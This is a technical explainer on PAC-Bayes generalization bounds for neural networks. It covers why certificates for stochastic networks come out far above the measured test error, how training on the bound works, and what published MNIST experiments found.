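# PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks: why they overstate the error of stochastic networks, and what testing the posterior-mean network does and does not solve

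## What a PAC-Bayes bound promises, and for which network

A PAC-Bayes bound uses a model's performance on its training data to give a guaranteed upper limit on its error on new data. For neural networks, this limit is usually well above the error measured in tests. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained a network to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The bound gave an upper limit of 31.6 per cent on its error, and the network misread 9.2 per cent of the test images. A simpler network from the same training run, which the bound does not cover, misread 5.6 per cent.

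"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's term for guarantees that hold with high probability and within a margin of error. David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds at the end of the 1990s. They drew little notice in deep learning until *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave upper bounds on error below 100 per cent for networks with millions of weights trained on only tens of thousands of examples.

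### Risk, and the trouble with measuring it on training data

A neural network computes its answer from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network labels a set of examples well. The simplest way to score an answer is the zero-one loss, which is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The *risk* of a network is its expected loss on a new example from the same source as the training data, so under the zero-one loss it is the probability of a mistake. We can't compute the risk because we don't know the source exactly, but we can compute the *empirical risk*, the average loss on the examples in hand.

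For a network that someone chose before seeing the examples, the two numbers are close. Training breaks this condition, since it picks the weights precisely because they do well on those examples, and the empirical risk then tends to come out too low. One remedy is to count the candidates. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, takes 100 classifiers, the best of which errs on 26 per cent of 1,000 examples. Allowing for the choice among 100 adds 6.2 percentage points, so with 95 per cent confidence the risk is below 32.2 per cent. The addition grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is harmless for 100 classifiers and ruinous for neural networks. Give a small network 100 hidden units, images of 100 by 100 pixels and weights that can only be +1 or −1, and it has 2 to the power 1,000,100 possible settings. With 10,000 examples the same formula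 then yields a limit of about 590 per cent. (Alquier prints 13.58, or 1,358 per cent, which seems to be a slip of arithmetic; neither figure tells us anything about an error rate.)

For networks with continuous weights, classical theory replaces the count with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the network could label in every possible way. A neural network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of weights, so the resulting limit stays above 100 per cent until there are as many examples as weights. Dziugaite and Roy note that on MNIST, 72 hidden units in the first layer are already too many for the limit to fall below 100 per cent.

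### Prior, posterior and the KL term

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the count of candidates with a distance between two probability distributions over the weights, the *prior* and the *posterior*. The practitioner chooses the prior without using the data on which the bound will be computed. It is often a bell curve for each weight, centred on the random value at which training starts. Training produces the posterior, which is typically also a bell curve for each weight, but with a learned centre and width.

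The terms "prior" and "posterior" are misleading in PAC-Bayes. In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses beliefs and Bayes's rule turns it into the posterior, but in PAC-Bayes the prior is only a reference point and the posterior may be any distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, keeps the word "prior" in quotation marks for this reason. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that it generally makes no sense to ask whether a PAC-Bayes posterior approximates the "true" posterior, because there is no true posterior.

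The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, or *KL term*. It is the natural logarithm of how much more probable the weights are under the posterior than under the prior, averaged over weights drawn from the posterior. It is measured in nats and is zero if the two distributions coincide. If the prior is uniform over 1,000 networks and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them, the KL term is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, the same penalty that counting candidates would give. The KL term improves on counting when the posterior is spread over many networks, because a broad posterior that overlaps with the prior can have a small KL term even though the number of possible networks is infinite.

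### The bound and how to read a limit off it

The version in general use today is the one that Maurer (2004) proved in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q at once,

kl(r ‖ R) ≤ [ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n / δ) ] / n

Here P is the prior and n is the number of examples on which one computes the bound, at least 8. R is the risk averaged over networks drawn from Q, and r is their average empirical risk on the n examples. The small kl on the left measures how far apart two error rates are:

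kl(r ‖ R) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − R))

It is zero when r and R are equal and increases as R rises above r. The theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1, including the zero-one loss.

δ is the tolerated probability, say 0.05, that the random draw of training examples makes the inequality false. A researcher who repeated the whole procedure with fresh training sets would expect the inequality to fail in at most 5 per cent of the repetitions. For any particular training set, the inequality is either true or false, and the 95 per cent describes the reliability of the method. This guarantee assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that future inputs come from the same distribution. Langford calls independence the only assumption in this theory that one cannot verify.

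To get a limit on R, which appears inside the kl, one solves the inequality for R. The left side increases as R rises above r, so the largest R that the inequality allows is the value at which the two sides are equal. This value is called the *certificate*, and a computer can find it in a fraction of a second. Suppose that n is 10,000, δ is 0.05, networks drawn from the posterior err on 2 per cent of the training examples, and the KL term is 500 nats. The logarithm is ln 4,000, about 8.3, so the right side is 508.3/10,000, or 0.051. At R = 5 per cent the kl is 0.012, which the inequality allows. At R = 10 per cent the kl is about 0.051, so the certificate is about 10 per cent.

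With a KL term of zero, the same calculation would give 2.6 per cent, so nearly all of the gap between 2 and 10 per cent comes from the 500 nats and little from the logarithm. A cruder form of the theorem limits R − r to the square root of half the right side. It needs no search, but it is much looser when error rates are small, so here it gives 18 per cent.

### Why it holds for every posterior at once

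The guarantee holds even if we choose the posterior after looking at the data. This seems odd at first, but the reason is clear from the short proof.

Maurer showed that, for any fixed network, the average of exp(n · kl(r ‖ R)) over all the training sets one might have drawn is at most 2√n. This bound still holds after also averaging over networks drawn from the prior, because the prior does not depend on the training set and the two averages can be taken in either order. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So for all but a fraction δ of training sets, the prior average of exp(n · kl) is at most 2√n/δ. This is the only probabilistic step in the argument, and it does not involve the posterior.

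The rest of the proof uses an inequality that always holds, which Alquier's tutorial uses throughout and credits in its general form to Donsker and Varadhan. For any function of the weights, the posterior average is at most the KL term plus the logarithm of the prior average of the function's exponential. Applied to n · kl(r ‖ R), the inequality bounds the posterior average by KL + ln(2√n/δ). Dividing by n gives the right side of the theorem. Since kl is convex, the kl between the averaged error rates is at most the average of the individual kls.

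Unless the training set is one of the unlucky ones, the inequality holds for all posteriors at once. A practitioner can therefore train, inspect the result and retrain differently without adding a penalty to the bound for the search, as long as the prior stays fixed. If the prior depends on the n training examples, the proof fails because it can no longer swap the average over the prior with the average over training sets.

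### Three networks from one posterior

A posterior is a distribution, and to label an image one has to turn it into a predictor. There are three usual ways.

The *stochastic network*, called the Gibbs predictor in older papers, draws new weights from the posterior for every input. The *posterior-mean network* fixes each weight at the mean of its Gaussian posterior, so it is deterministic. The *majority vote* draws many networks and returns the label that most often results for the input. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used 100 draws, and in the opening experiment the vote misclassified 5.7 per cent of the test images.

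Suppose 70 per cent of the sampled networks read an image of a 3 correctly and 30 per cent read it as an 8. The stochastic network misclassifies the image 30 per cent of the time, while the majority vote, given enough draws, is always right. If the proportions were reversed, the vote would always be wrong, while the stochastic network would still be right 30 per cent of the time. These proportions don't determine the posterior-mean network's answer, because it averages weights rather than predictions. In practice it tends to do well. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) reports an MNIST network with a certificate of 33.5 per cent. Its test error was 16.3 per cent for the stochastic network, 9.6 per cent for the posterior mean and 9.3 per cent for the majority vote.

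The theorem covers only the first of the three, the stochastic network, because R is the average risk over random draws of the weights. It gives no specific guarantee for any one draw. A single point such as the mean has probability zero under a bell curve, so replacing the network there with one that mislabels every image would change neither side of the inequality.

Applying the theorem to a posterior that puts all its probability on the mean does not work either, because such a point mass generally has an infinite KL term when the prior is continuous. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (2026) describes the same mismatch in controller design, where the theory certifies randomised behaviour but engineers deploy one deterministic controller. Narrowing the bell curves makes the stochastic network almost always agree with the mean network, but the KL term grows without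 limit as the widths shrink, and every weight adds to the increase. Dziugaite and Roy stated their result for the stochastic network and said it would be interesting to achieve tighter control over the mean network.

### Valid, non-vacuous, tight

Three words describe the quality of a certificate, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A certificate is *valid* if the theorem's conditions hold: the prior does not depend on the n examples, the examples are independent draws, and the predictor is the one the theorem covers. Validity does not depend on the size of the limit, so even a limit of 590 per cent can be valid.

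A bound on the error rate is *non-vacuous* if it is below 100 per cent, the highest rate possible. With ten equally common classes, random guessing is wrong 90 per cent of the time, so García-Pérez and colleagues treat any bound above 90 per cent as vacuous.

A bound is *tight* if it lies close to the true risk; otherwise it is loose, or conservative. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds for a two-class version of MNIST were between 16 and 22 per cent, while bounds computed from held-out data were around 3 per cent. Their bounds were a breakthrough because they were non-vacuous, but they were still far from tight.

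The usual standard for judging whether a bound is tight is the *test-set bound*, which is computed by counting a predictor's mistakes on examples that played no part in training or choosing it. Each of these examples is then like a toss of the same biased coin, and the bound is the largest error rate at which the probability of so few mistakes is still at least δ. In Langford's example, a rain forecaster errs on 38 of 100 days, and an exact calculation gives an interval of 30 to 47 per cent for its error rate at 90 per cent confidence. Langford calls the test-set bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because, for a predictor whose risk is not too small, it fails with probability almost exactly δ.

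MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the interval there is much narrower. For the stochastic network in the opening experiment, a test-set bound is about 9.8 per cent at 97.5 per cent confidence, while the PAC-Bayes certificate is 31.6 per cent. The test-set bound is equally valid for the posterior-mean network, where it is about 6.1 per cent, because it holds for any predictor built without using the test examples.

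Images set aside for testing cannot be used to improve the network. This matters little with 70,000 digits but a great deal with a few hundred medical scans. PAC-Bayes bounds could allow training and certifying on the same data, which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call self-certified learning. They also concede that certificates will not impress anyone until they come close to the error on a test set.

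## Training a stochastic network on its bound and computing the certificate

Since the bound holds for every posterior at once, a practitioner can search for the posterior with the smallest certificate, as McAllester suggested in 1999. Nobody can find the exact best distribution over hundreds of thousands of weights, so in 2017 Dziugaite and Roy considered only posteriors in which each weight has an independent Gaussian distribution. They optimized these distributions with gradient descent. Most later work follows their procedure or a variant of it.

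### Choosing the prior and the starting point

Dziugaite and Roy first gave every weight a Gaussian prior with the same variance v, centred on the weight's random initial value w₀. The centre can be random because, as *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari, 2019) explains, the theorem only requires that the prior not depend on the data, and the initial values are drawn without using it.

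Centring the prior on zero gives much worse bounds, because many different lists of weights describe the same network. Swapping two hidden units (intermediate nodes) together with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs, so a layer of 600 units has 600! equivalent orderings. A posterior spread evenly over all of them would have a smaller KL term against a zero-centred prior, by at most ln 600!, or about 3,240 nats, but nobody has a practical way to compute that KL term. The random initial weights w₀ already single out one ordering, and ordinary training is unlikely to change it, so the trained weights tend to lie in a region that a prior centred on w₀ covers better.

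The next step is to train the network in the ordinary way. The resulting weights become the initial means of the posterior, while the prior stays at w₀. Each weight gets its own variance s, which Dziugaite and Roy initially set to the absolute value of the weight. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use a data-free prior, they skip the ordinary training and start the posterior at the prior.

With Gaussians, the KL term has a simple formula. A weight with mean w and variance s contributes

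½ [ (w − w₀)²/v + s/v − 1 + ln(v/s) ]

and the KL term is the sum over all weights. Moving a mean by one prior standard deviation costs half a nat. Halving the width of a bell curve costs about 0.32 nats. That sounds cheap, but if each of 471,000 weights did it, the total would be about 150,000 nats, far too many for 55,000 examples. Most weights therefore have to stay almost exactly as the prior describes them.

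### Paying for the choice of prior variance

The prior variance v strongly affects the bound. If v is too small, moving any mean away from its prior value adds a lot to the KL divergence. If v is too large, the posterior must either be very noisy or be narrower than the prior, which also increases the KL divergence. The best value of v depends on the trained weights, but the prior must not depend on the training data.

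One can fix a list of priors in advance and make the bound hold for all of them together. Dziugaite and Roy allowed the values v = 0.1 · exp(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that neighbouring values differ by about 1 per cent. They gave the bound for the j-th prior a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, these probabilities add up to δ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one bound fails is no larger than this sum. All the bounds therefore hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and one may pick the best after seeing the data.

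Choosing v from the list adds a penalty of ln(π²j²/6) nats, because the j-th bound has a smaller failure probability than δ. Dziugaite and Roy started from v = e⁻⁶, a standard deviation of about 0.05. This corresponds to j ≈ 370 and a penalty of about 12 nats, or 0.0002 per example over 55,000 examples. They treated v as continuous during training, adjusted it by gradient descent, and then rounded it to a neighbouring value on the list.

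*Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* (Reeb, Doerr and colleagues, 2018) gives a second derivation that shows why a list is necessary. It combines all the priors into one mixture, with probability pⱼ on the j-th. The mixture's density is everywhere at least pⱼ times the j-th prior's density, so the KL term against the mixture is at most the KL term against the j-th prior plus ln(1/pⱼ). With a continuous range of priors, each individual prior would have probability zero, and the extra term would be infinite.

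The same logic applies to other settings that a practitioner tunes using the certificate, such as learning rates. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues note that when n is 30,000, even 42 million combinations of settings would add at most ln(42,000,000)/30,000, or about 0.0006, to the right side of the bound.

### Gradient descent with noisy weights

Each training step begins by drawing a random number ξ from a standard bell curve for every weight and setting the weight to

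w + ξ√s

The network processes the training examples with these weights, and training reduces its loss plus a penalty for the KL term. Each random weight is its mean w plus its standard deviation s times the noise ξ. Because ξ does not depend on w or s, one can differentiate with respect to both. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, gives the gradient of the loss at the sampled weight. This is also the gradient for the mean, and multiplying it by ξ gives the gradient for the standard deviation. One draw gives only a rough estimate, but the estimates are right on average, and the gradient calculation takes at most about twice as long as in ordinary training.

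It may not be obvious how this procedure decides how noisy each weight should be. Suppose that, as a single weight moves away from its best value, the loss rises like a parabola with curvature h. Noise of variance s then adds ½hs to the average loss. Let c be the weight that the training objective puts on one nat. Balancing the extra loss against the KL term gives

s = 1 / (1/v + h/c)

If the loss is flat in this direction, h is zero and the weight keeps the full variance of the prior, so its variance adds nothing to the KL term. If the loss is steeply curved, the weight needs a narrow bell curve and the KL term rises. Dziugaite and Roy therefore connect their method with the old idea that networks generalise well at "flat minima". They hypothesised that ordinary training finds good solutions only where a large volume of nearby solutions is almost as good.

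Their runs took 200,000 steps, each using the whole training set and one fresh draw of noise. They adjusted the logarithms of the variances to keep the variances positive.

### Why training needs a substitute for the error rate

The certificate concerns the zero-one loss, which gradient descent cannot minimize directly. A tiny change in a single network's weights almost never changes a predicted label, so the number of mistakes is piecewise constant in the weights and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

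The error rate of the stochastic network does not have this problem in principle. *Wide stochastic networks* (2021) explains that a distribution over weights spreads across many steps of the staircase, so its average error changes smoothly as the distribution moves. But nobody can compute this average exactly for a general network, and an estimate from a few sampled networks again changes in steps.

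The usual solution is a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that is small when the network confidently gives the right label. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, Dziugaite and Roy used the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yf))/ln 2, where y is the label and f is the network's output. This loss is never below the zero-one loss. For ten classes, the standard choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label.

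The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, but cross-entropy has no upper limit. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore treat any probability below 0.00001 as 0.00001 and divide the cross-entropy by ln 100,000, about 11.5. The rescaled loss is valid in the theorem, but it is much smaller than the error rate. If a network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.4 and another digit 0.6, the zero-one loss is 1 and the rescaled cross-entropy is 0.08. In their opening experiment, the zero-one loss on the training data was 9.5 per cent and the rescaled cross-entropy was 2.8 per cent. Minimising the bound on the rescaled cross-entropy is therefore not the same as minimising the bound on the error rate.

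García-Pérez and colleagues correct for this mismatch during training. They observed that the zero-one loss is roughly proportional to the rescaled cross-entropy over a run, so they estimate the ratio from running averages of both and multiply the cross-entropy gradient by it.

Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021), in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, avoid the surrogate altogether. They draw random weights for every layer except the last and pass the input through them. The last layer then multiplies known numbers by independent Gaussian weights and adds them up, so its outputs are Gaussian too. Suppose that there are two classes, and that the correct output has mean M₁ and variance V₁ and the wrong one M₂ and V₂. The probability of a mistake is

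Φ( (M₂ − M₁) / √(V₁ + V₂) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. With means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, it is 15.9 per cent. Raising the correct mean to 1.1 lowers it to 13.6 per cent, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. With more classes there is no closed formula, but Clerico and colleagues construct an estimate whose average and average gradient are both correct. Their method gave better results than the training of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues in all their experiments, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

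### Two forerunners

Training a network with a KL penalty in its loss is much older than the 2017 work. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp gave each weight a mean and a variance and minimised the expected squared error plus the KL term.

Their argument came from data compression. A sender has to transmit a network's weights and its remaining errors to a receiver in as few bits as possible. To send a noisy weight, the sender uses random bits to pick a precise value from the posterior and encodes that value with the prior. The receiver can later rerun the learning algorithm, recover the posterior and work out which random bits the sender used. Because the receiver gets those bits too, they are subtracted from the bits used to encode the weight, and the difference is exactly the KL term.

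Hinton and van Camp could do the calculation exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs, and they did not compute a bound on the risk. They also fitted the prior's mean and variance to the data, which they called "a funny kind of prior", and ignored the description length of these two numbers. Dziugaite and Roy's method accounts for fitting the prior variance by taking a union bound over v.

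*(Not) Bounding the True Error* (Langford and Caruana, 2001) computed a bound on the error rate of a network with noisy weights. Langford and Caruana trained a network in the ordinary way, then found, for each weight, the variance at which noise on that weight alone lowered training accuracy by a fixed amount, 1 or 5 percentage points. Noise on all the weights together lowers accuracy more, so they shrank all the variances by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy was back at the target. They then applied the PAC-Bayes bound to the resulting stochastic network.

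Their networks had only two hidden units and were trained on 100 and 200 examples. The bounds were two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the best available ones for ordinary networks, which were far above 100 per cent. The noise also raised the error less than they had expected. On a census dataset, they allowed it to lower training accuracy by 1 percentage point, and the error on new data rose by only about half a point.

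Dziugaite and Roy explain that this recipe does not carry over to large networks because, when a network has far more weights than it needs, changing a single weight often has a negligible effect on the training error. Testing weights one at a time therefore does not show which of them matter. Gradient descent on the bound adjusts all the variances together.

### Which form of the bound to minimise

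Let K be the right side of the bound, (KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n. The certificate is the largest R that the bound allows. No formula for it is known, so most researchers have trained on simpler upper bounds on it, which they get by replacing the small kl with a smaller expression that they can solve for R.

Dziugaite and Roy used Pinsker's inequality, kl(r ‖ R) ≥ 2(R − r)², which gives the square-root form. A refined version, kl(r ‖ R) ≥ (R − r)²/(2R), is stronger when R is below 1/4. Rivasplata and colleagues solved it for R to get the quadratic form. Thiemann and colleagues (2017) derived the lambda form from the same refined inequality, adding an adjustable number λ. García-Pérez and colleagues added two more forms in 2025. One strengthens the refined Pinsker inequality by a factor of 1/(1 − r). The other improves on Tolstikhin and Seldin's 2013 bound.

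The table applies each form to the previous section's example (10,000 examples, a KL term of 500 nats and K of 0.051), and then to the same K with a training error of 40 per cent.

| Form | Upper limit on R | r = 2% | r = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (Pinsker) | r + √(K/2) | 17.9% | 55.9% |
| Quadratic | (√(r + K/2) + √(K/2))² | 13.9% | 65.9% |
| Lambda, with the best λ | r/(1 − λ/2) + K/(λ(1 − λ/2)) | 13.9% | 65.9% |
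| Tighter refined Pinsker | (√(r + a) + √a)², with a = K(1 − r)/2 | 13.7% | 59.0% |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | r + K + √(2rK) | 11.6% | 65.2% |
| Inverted bound | solved numerically | 10.0% | 55.9% |

The square-root form is almost exact for moderate error rates but loose for the small ones that good networks have. In the extreme case of zero training error, with K at 0.01, the inverted bound is 1.0 per cent and the square-root form gives 7.1 per cent. The quadratic form gives 2 per cent, and the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin form about 1 per cent.

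García-Pérez and colleagues mapped which closed formula is tightest for each combination of r and K. The square-root bound is tightest over the largest area, their refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound when both r and K are small, and their version of Pinsker's inequality when r is large. For instance, with r at 80 per cent and K still at 0.051, the Pinsker version gives a bound of 93.8 per cent and the square root gives 95.9 per cent. An untrained ten-class network is in the region where the Pinsker version is tightest, since it errs about 90 per cent of the time.

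The lambda form, when minimized over λ, gives the same bound as the quadratic form, so their rows are identical. Its advantage is that, for a fixed λ, it is a weighted sum of the training loss and the KL term. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues start with λ at 1 and alternate between adjusting the posterior and adjusting λ.

It is also possible to do without these substitutes. The inverted bound has no formula, but its slopes do, and differentiating the equation kl(r ‖ R) = K gives them:

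∂R/∂K = 1 / [ (1 − r)/(1 − R) − r/R ]

∂R/∂r = ln[ R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)) ] · ∂R/∂K

At each step, the algorithm finds R numerically, computes the two slopes and uses them to combine the gradients of r and K. García-Pérez and colleagues present this as a training method for neural networks and trace the idea to 2009 work by Germain and colleagues on linear classifiers. Others used it in between, including Reeb and colleagues, who trained Gaussian processes this way in 2018 and suggested that earlier authors had avoided it because the derivatives looked difficult. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) and *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) use the same derivatives.

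Dziugaite and Roy preferred the square-root form because it keeps a useful slope even when its value exceeds 100 per cent. When K is large, the inverted bound is close to 100 per cent and almost flat, so gradient descent on it makes little progress.

In training, these objectives differ in how many extra nats of K they accept for a given reduction in training error. The gradient of each objective is a weighted sum of the gradients of r and K, and only the ratio of the two weights affects its direction. In the first column of the table, removing one percentage point of training error offsets up to 169 extra nats under the inverted bound, 147 under the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin form, 86 under the quadratic form, and only 64 under the square root. Training with the square-root form therefore sacrifices accuracy too readily to keep the network near the prior.

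This view also explains why it can help to multiply the KL term by a tuned factor η, which many researchers have done simply because it seemed to work. Bayes by Backprop (Blundell et al., 2015), for example, minimises r + η · KL/n. García-Pérez and colleagues show that the right η can correct a poor weighting of KL against r, so that a good solution under one objective is also a critical point of another. When they tuned η separately for three objectives, all three reached the same certificate for the error rate.

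Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared four training objectives on ten-class MNIST, using the same fully connected network and a data-free prior. The quadratic objective produced the network of the opening experiment and the lowest certificate, 31.6 per cent, followed by the lambda objective at 32.8 and the square-root objective at 33.0. The test errors of these stochastic networks differed more, at 9.2, 7.3 and 14.1 per cent respectively. Bayes by Backprop gave by far the most accurate stochastic network, with a test error of 2.9 per cent, but its KL term was about five times that of the quadratic objective and its certificate was 55.2 per cent.

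### From the trained posterior to a certificate

After training, one computes the certificate for the zero-one loss with the inverted bound. The certificate is valid whatever surrogate or approximation produced the posterior, but a poor objective can make it larger.

The KL term follows exactly from the formula for Gaussians. The training error r of the stochastic network does not, because it is an average over infinitely many networks. Langford and Caruana solved this problem by sampling. They drew networks from the posterior, recorded how often they erred on the training data, and then allowed for the chance that this sample was luckier than the true average. If m is the number of sampled networks and r̂ their observed error rate, then with probability at least 1 − δ′

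kl(r̂ ‖ r) ≤ ln(2/δ′) / m

This has the same form as the PAC-Bayes bound but no KL term, and inverting it the same way gives an upper limit on r.

Dziugaite and Roy sampled 150,000 networks and set δ′ to 0.01, so the right side was 0.000035. With an observed error of about 2.66 per cent, this gives a limit of 2.8 per cent. With only 1,000 networks, the limit would be 4.7 per cent. The large sample is worth having, even though running 150,000 networks on 55,000 images takes more than 8 billion classifications.

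The last step replaces r in the PAC-Bayes bound with this limit. This is valid because the certificate never decreases as r increases. The certificate can now fail because of an unlucky training set or an unlucky sample of networks, and the two probabilities add. With δ = 0.025 and δ′ = 0.01, it holds with probability at least 96.5 per cent.

To invert the bound, Dziugaite and Roy used Newton's method. The starting point is the square-root form, which is always at least as large as the answer. If it is 100 per cent or more, they record 100 per cent. Otherwise they repeat the update

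R ← R − [ kl(r ‖ R) − K ] / [ (1 − r)/(1 − R) − r/R ]

five times.

### What Dziugaite and Roy found

Dziugaite and Roy used MNIST with its ten digits merged into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, giving 55,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their networks had one to three hidden layers and between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, so even the smallest had about six weights per training image. They first trained the networks in the ordinary way for 20 passes through the data, which brought the training error to at most 0.2 per cent. They then optimised the square-root form of the bound, starting from the trained weights.

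| Hidden layers | Weights | Ordinary network, test error | Stochastic network, test error | KL term in nats | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
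| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |

The "ordinary network" in this table is the network before training on the bound. It differs from the posterior-mean network because the means moved during the optimisation, but they did not move far. Dziugaite and Roy measured the distance in units of the posterior's widths and found that the ordinary weights lay closer to the mean than any of 10,000 random draws.

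Adding noise roughly doubled the test error, from between 1.3 and 1.8 per cent to between 3.2 and 3.5 per cent. The training error of the stochastic networks rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 per cent, because the optimisation widened the bell curves to reduce the KL term. The certificates are about five to seven times the stochastic networks' test error. These figures are for two classes, so they are not directly comparable with the 31.6 per cent that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained for ten classes.

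The certificate depends only weakly on network size. The largest network has about seven times as many weights as the smallest, but its KL term is 1.5 times as large. For comparison, the best known upper bounds on the VC dimension of these networks ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

We can check the calculation for the network with 600 hidden units. Its KL term is 5,144 nats. Dziugaite and Roy used an older version of the theorem, in which the logarithm is ln(n/δ) and the division is by n − 1. Here ln(55,000/0.025) is 14.6, and the union bound over the prior variance adds about 12.3 if v is near its starting value, so the logarithmic terms come to about 27. This gives

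K = (5,144 + 27) / 54,999 ≈ 0.094

The training error of the stochastic network, after the correction for sampling, is 2.8 per cent. The square-root form gives 0.028 + √(0.094/2), or 24.5 per cent. Newton's method starts there, reaches 16.8 per cent after one step and 16.1 after two, and then stays put. At that value,

kl(0.028 ‖ 0.161) = 0.028 · ln(0.028/0.161) + 0.972 · ln(0.972/0.839) ≈ −0.049 + 0.143 = 0.094

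which matches K, and 16.1 per cent is the published certificate.

So inverting the bound instead of reporting the square-root form lowered the certificate by more than 8 percentage points without changing the network. On the same numbers, the quadratic form would give 24.1 per cent and the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin form 19.5. Near this solution, changing the KL term by about 550 nats changes the certificate by one percentage point. The KL term averages only 0.011 nats per weight, equivalent to moving each mean by about 15 per cent of a prior standard deviation.

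Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network with 600 hidden units on random labels. After 120 passes through the data, it had memorised nearly all the labels, with a training error of 0.7 per cent and a test error of 50.8 per cent. They then optimised the bound for 500,000 steps and ended with a KL term of 201,131 nats, which makes K about 3.7. The penalty in the square-root form alone was 135 per cent, so the certificate was vacuous.

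The prior itself would have been a much better posterior. Its KL term is zero and it would be wrong about half the time, which would give a certificate of about 52 per cent. Dziugaite and Roy remark that the optimisation should ideally have moved towards this solution, but it stopped with a training error of 11.2 per cent. Gradient descent on the bound can therefore end far from the best posterior, and a vacuous result does not prove that no good certificate exists. The networks trained on true and random labels had the same architecture and both fitted their training data almost perfectly, so a bound based only on network size and training error would be nearly the same for both. The KL term, however, was 39 times as large for the network trained on random labels.

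## Why the certificate comes out far above the real error

After ordinary training, the 2017 network with 600 hidden units had a test error of 1.8 per cent, while the certificate for its stochastic version was 16.1 per cent. Two figures in between help to divide up the gap. The stochastic network's test error was 3.4 per cent, and its certificate would be about 3.3 per cent if the training error were the same and the KL term were zero.

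The table repeats the calculation for two ten-class MNIST networks that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained with the quadratic objective and a data-free prior.

| Network | Ordinary training, test error | Stochastic network, test error | Certificate with the KL term set to zero | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, one hidden layer, two classes | 1.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 16.1% |
| Fully connected, ten classes | 1.5% | 9.2% | 10.1% | 31.6% |
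| Convolutional, ten classes | 0.9% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 21.7% |

The fourth column is hypothetical, because only the prior itself has a KL term of zero. It shows that the KL term adds 13, 21 and 16 percentage points to the three certificates. Most of the rest comes from noise and the other restrictions that training on the bound imposes.

The KL term allows for overfitting, but these networks hardly overfitted. The 2017 network's error was 2.8 per cent on its training images and 3.4 per cent on test images. The two ten-class networks did slightly better on the test images than on the training images. The allowance is large because the theorem holds for all posteriors at once, including those with the same KL term and training error that do much worse on new data.

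### How the KL term adds up

If the prior and posterior are Gaussian, narrowing a weight's variance to a hundredth of the prior's adds ½(0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 1.8 nats, to the KL term, even if the weight's mean stays at the centre of the prior. Narrowing all 471,000 weights of the 2017 network this much would make the KL term about 850,000 nats, or 15 nats for each of the 55,000 training images.

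If a stochastic network makes no mistakes on the training data, its certificate is 1 − e^(−K), where K is the right side of the bound. The certificate is 63 per cent when K is one nat per image and more than 99.9999 per cent when K is 15 nats per image.

The KL term of the 2017 network was 5,144 nats, enough to narrow about 2,850 of its weights in this way, or 0.6 per cent. Spread evenly over all the weights, it comes to 0.011 nats per weight, enough to reduce each variance by only about a fifth.

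García-Pérez and colleagues argue that the main weakness of PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks is that the KL penalty grows with the number of weights, while a trained network varies in far fewer directions. Their results and those of others suggest that this growth can be slow. In the 2017 experiments, seven times as many weights raised the KL term by half. García-Pérez and colleagues found a similar increase on CIFAR-10 between two four-layer networks with 9,946 and 315,722 weights, and the certificate rose only from 73.8 to 75.8 per cent. With larger models, however, training returned the prior itself, so the KL term was zero and the certificate was vacuous.

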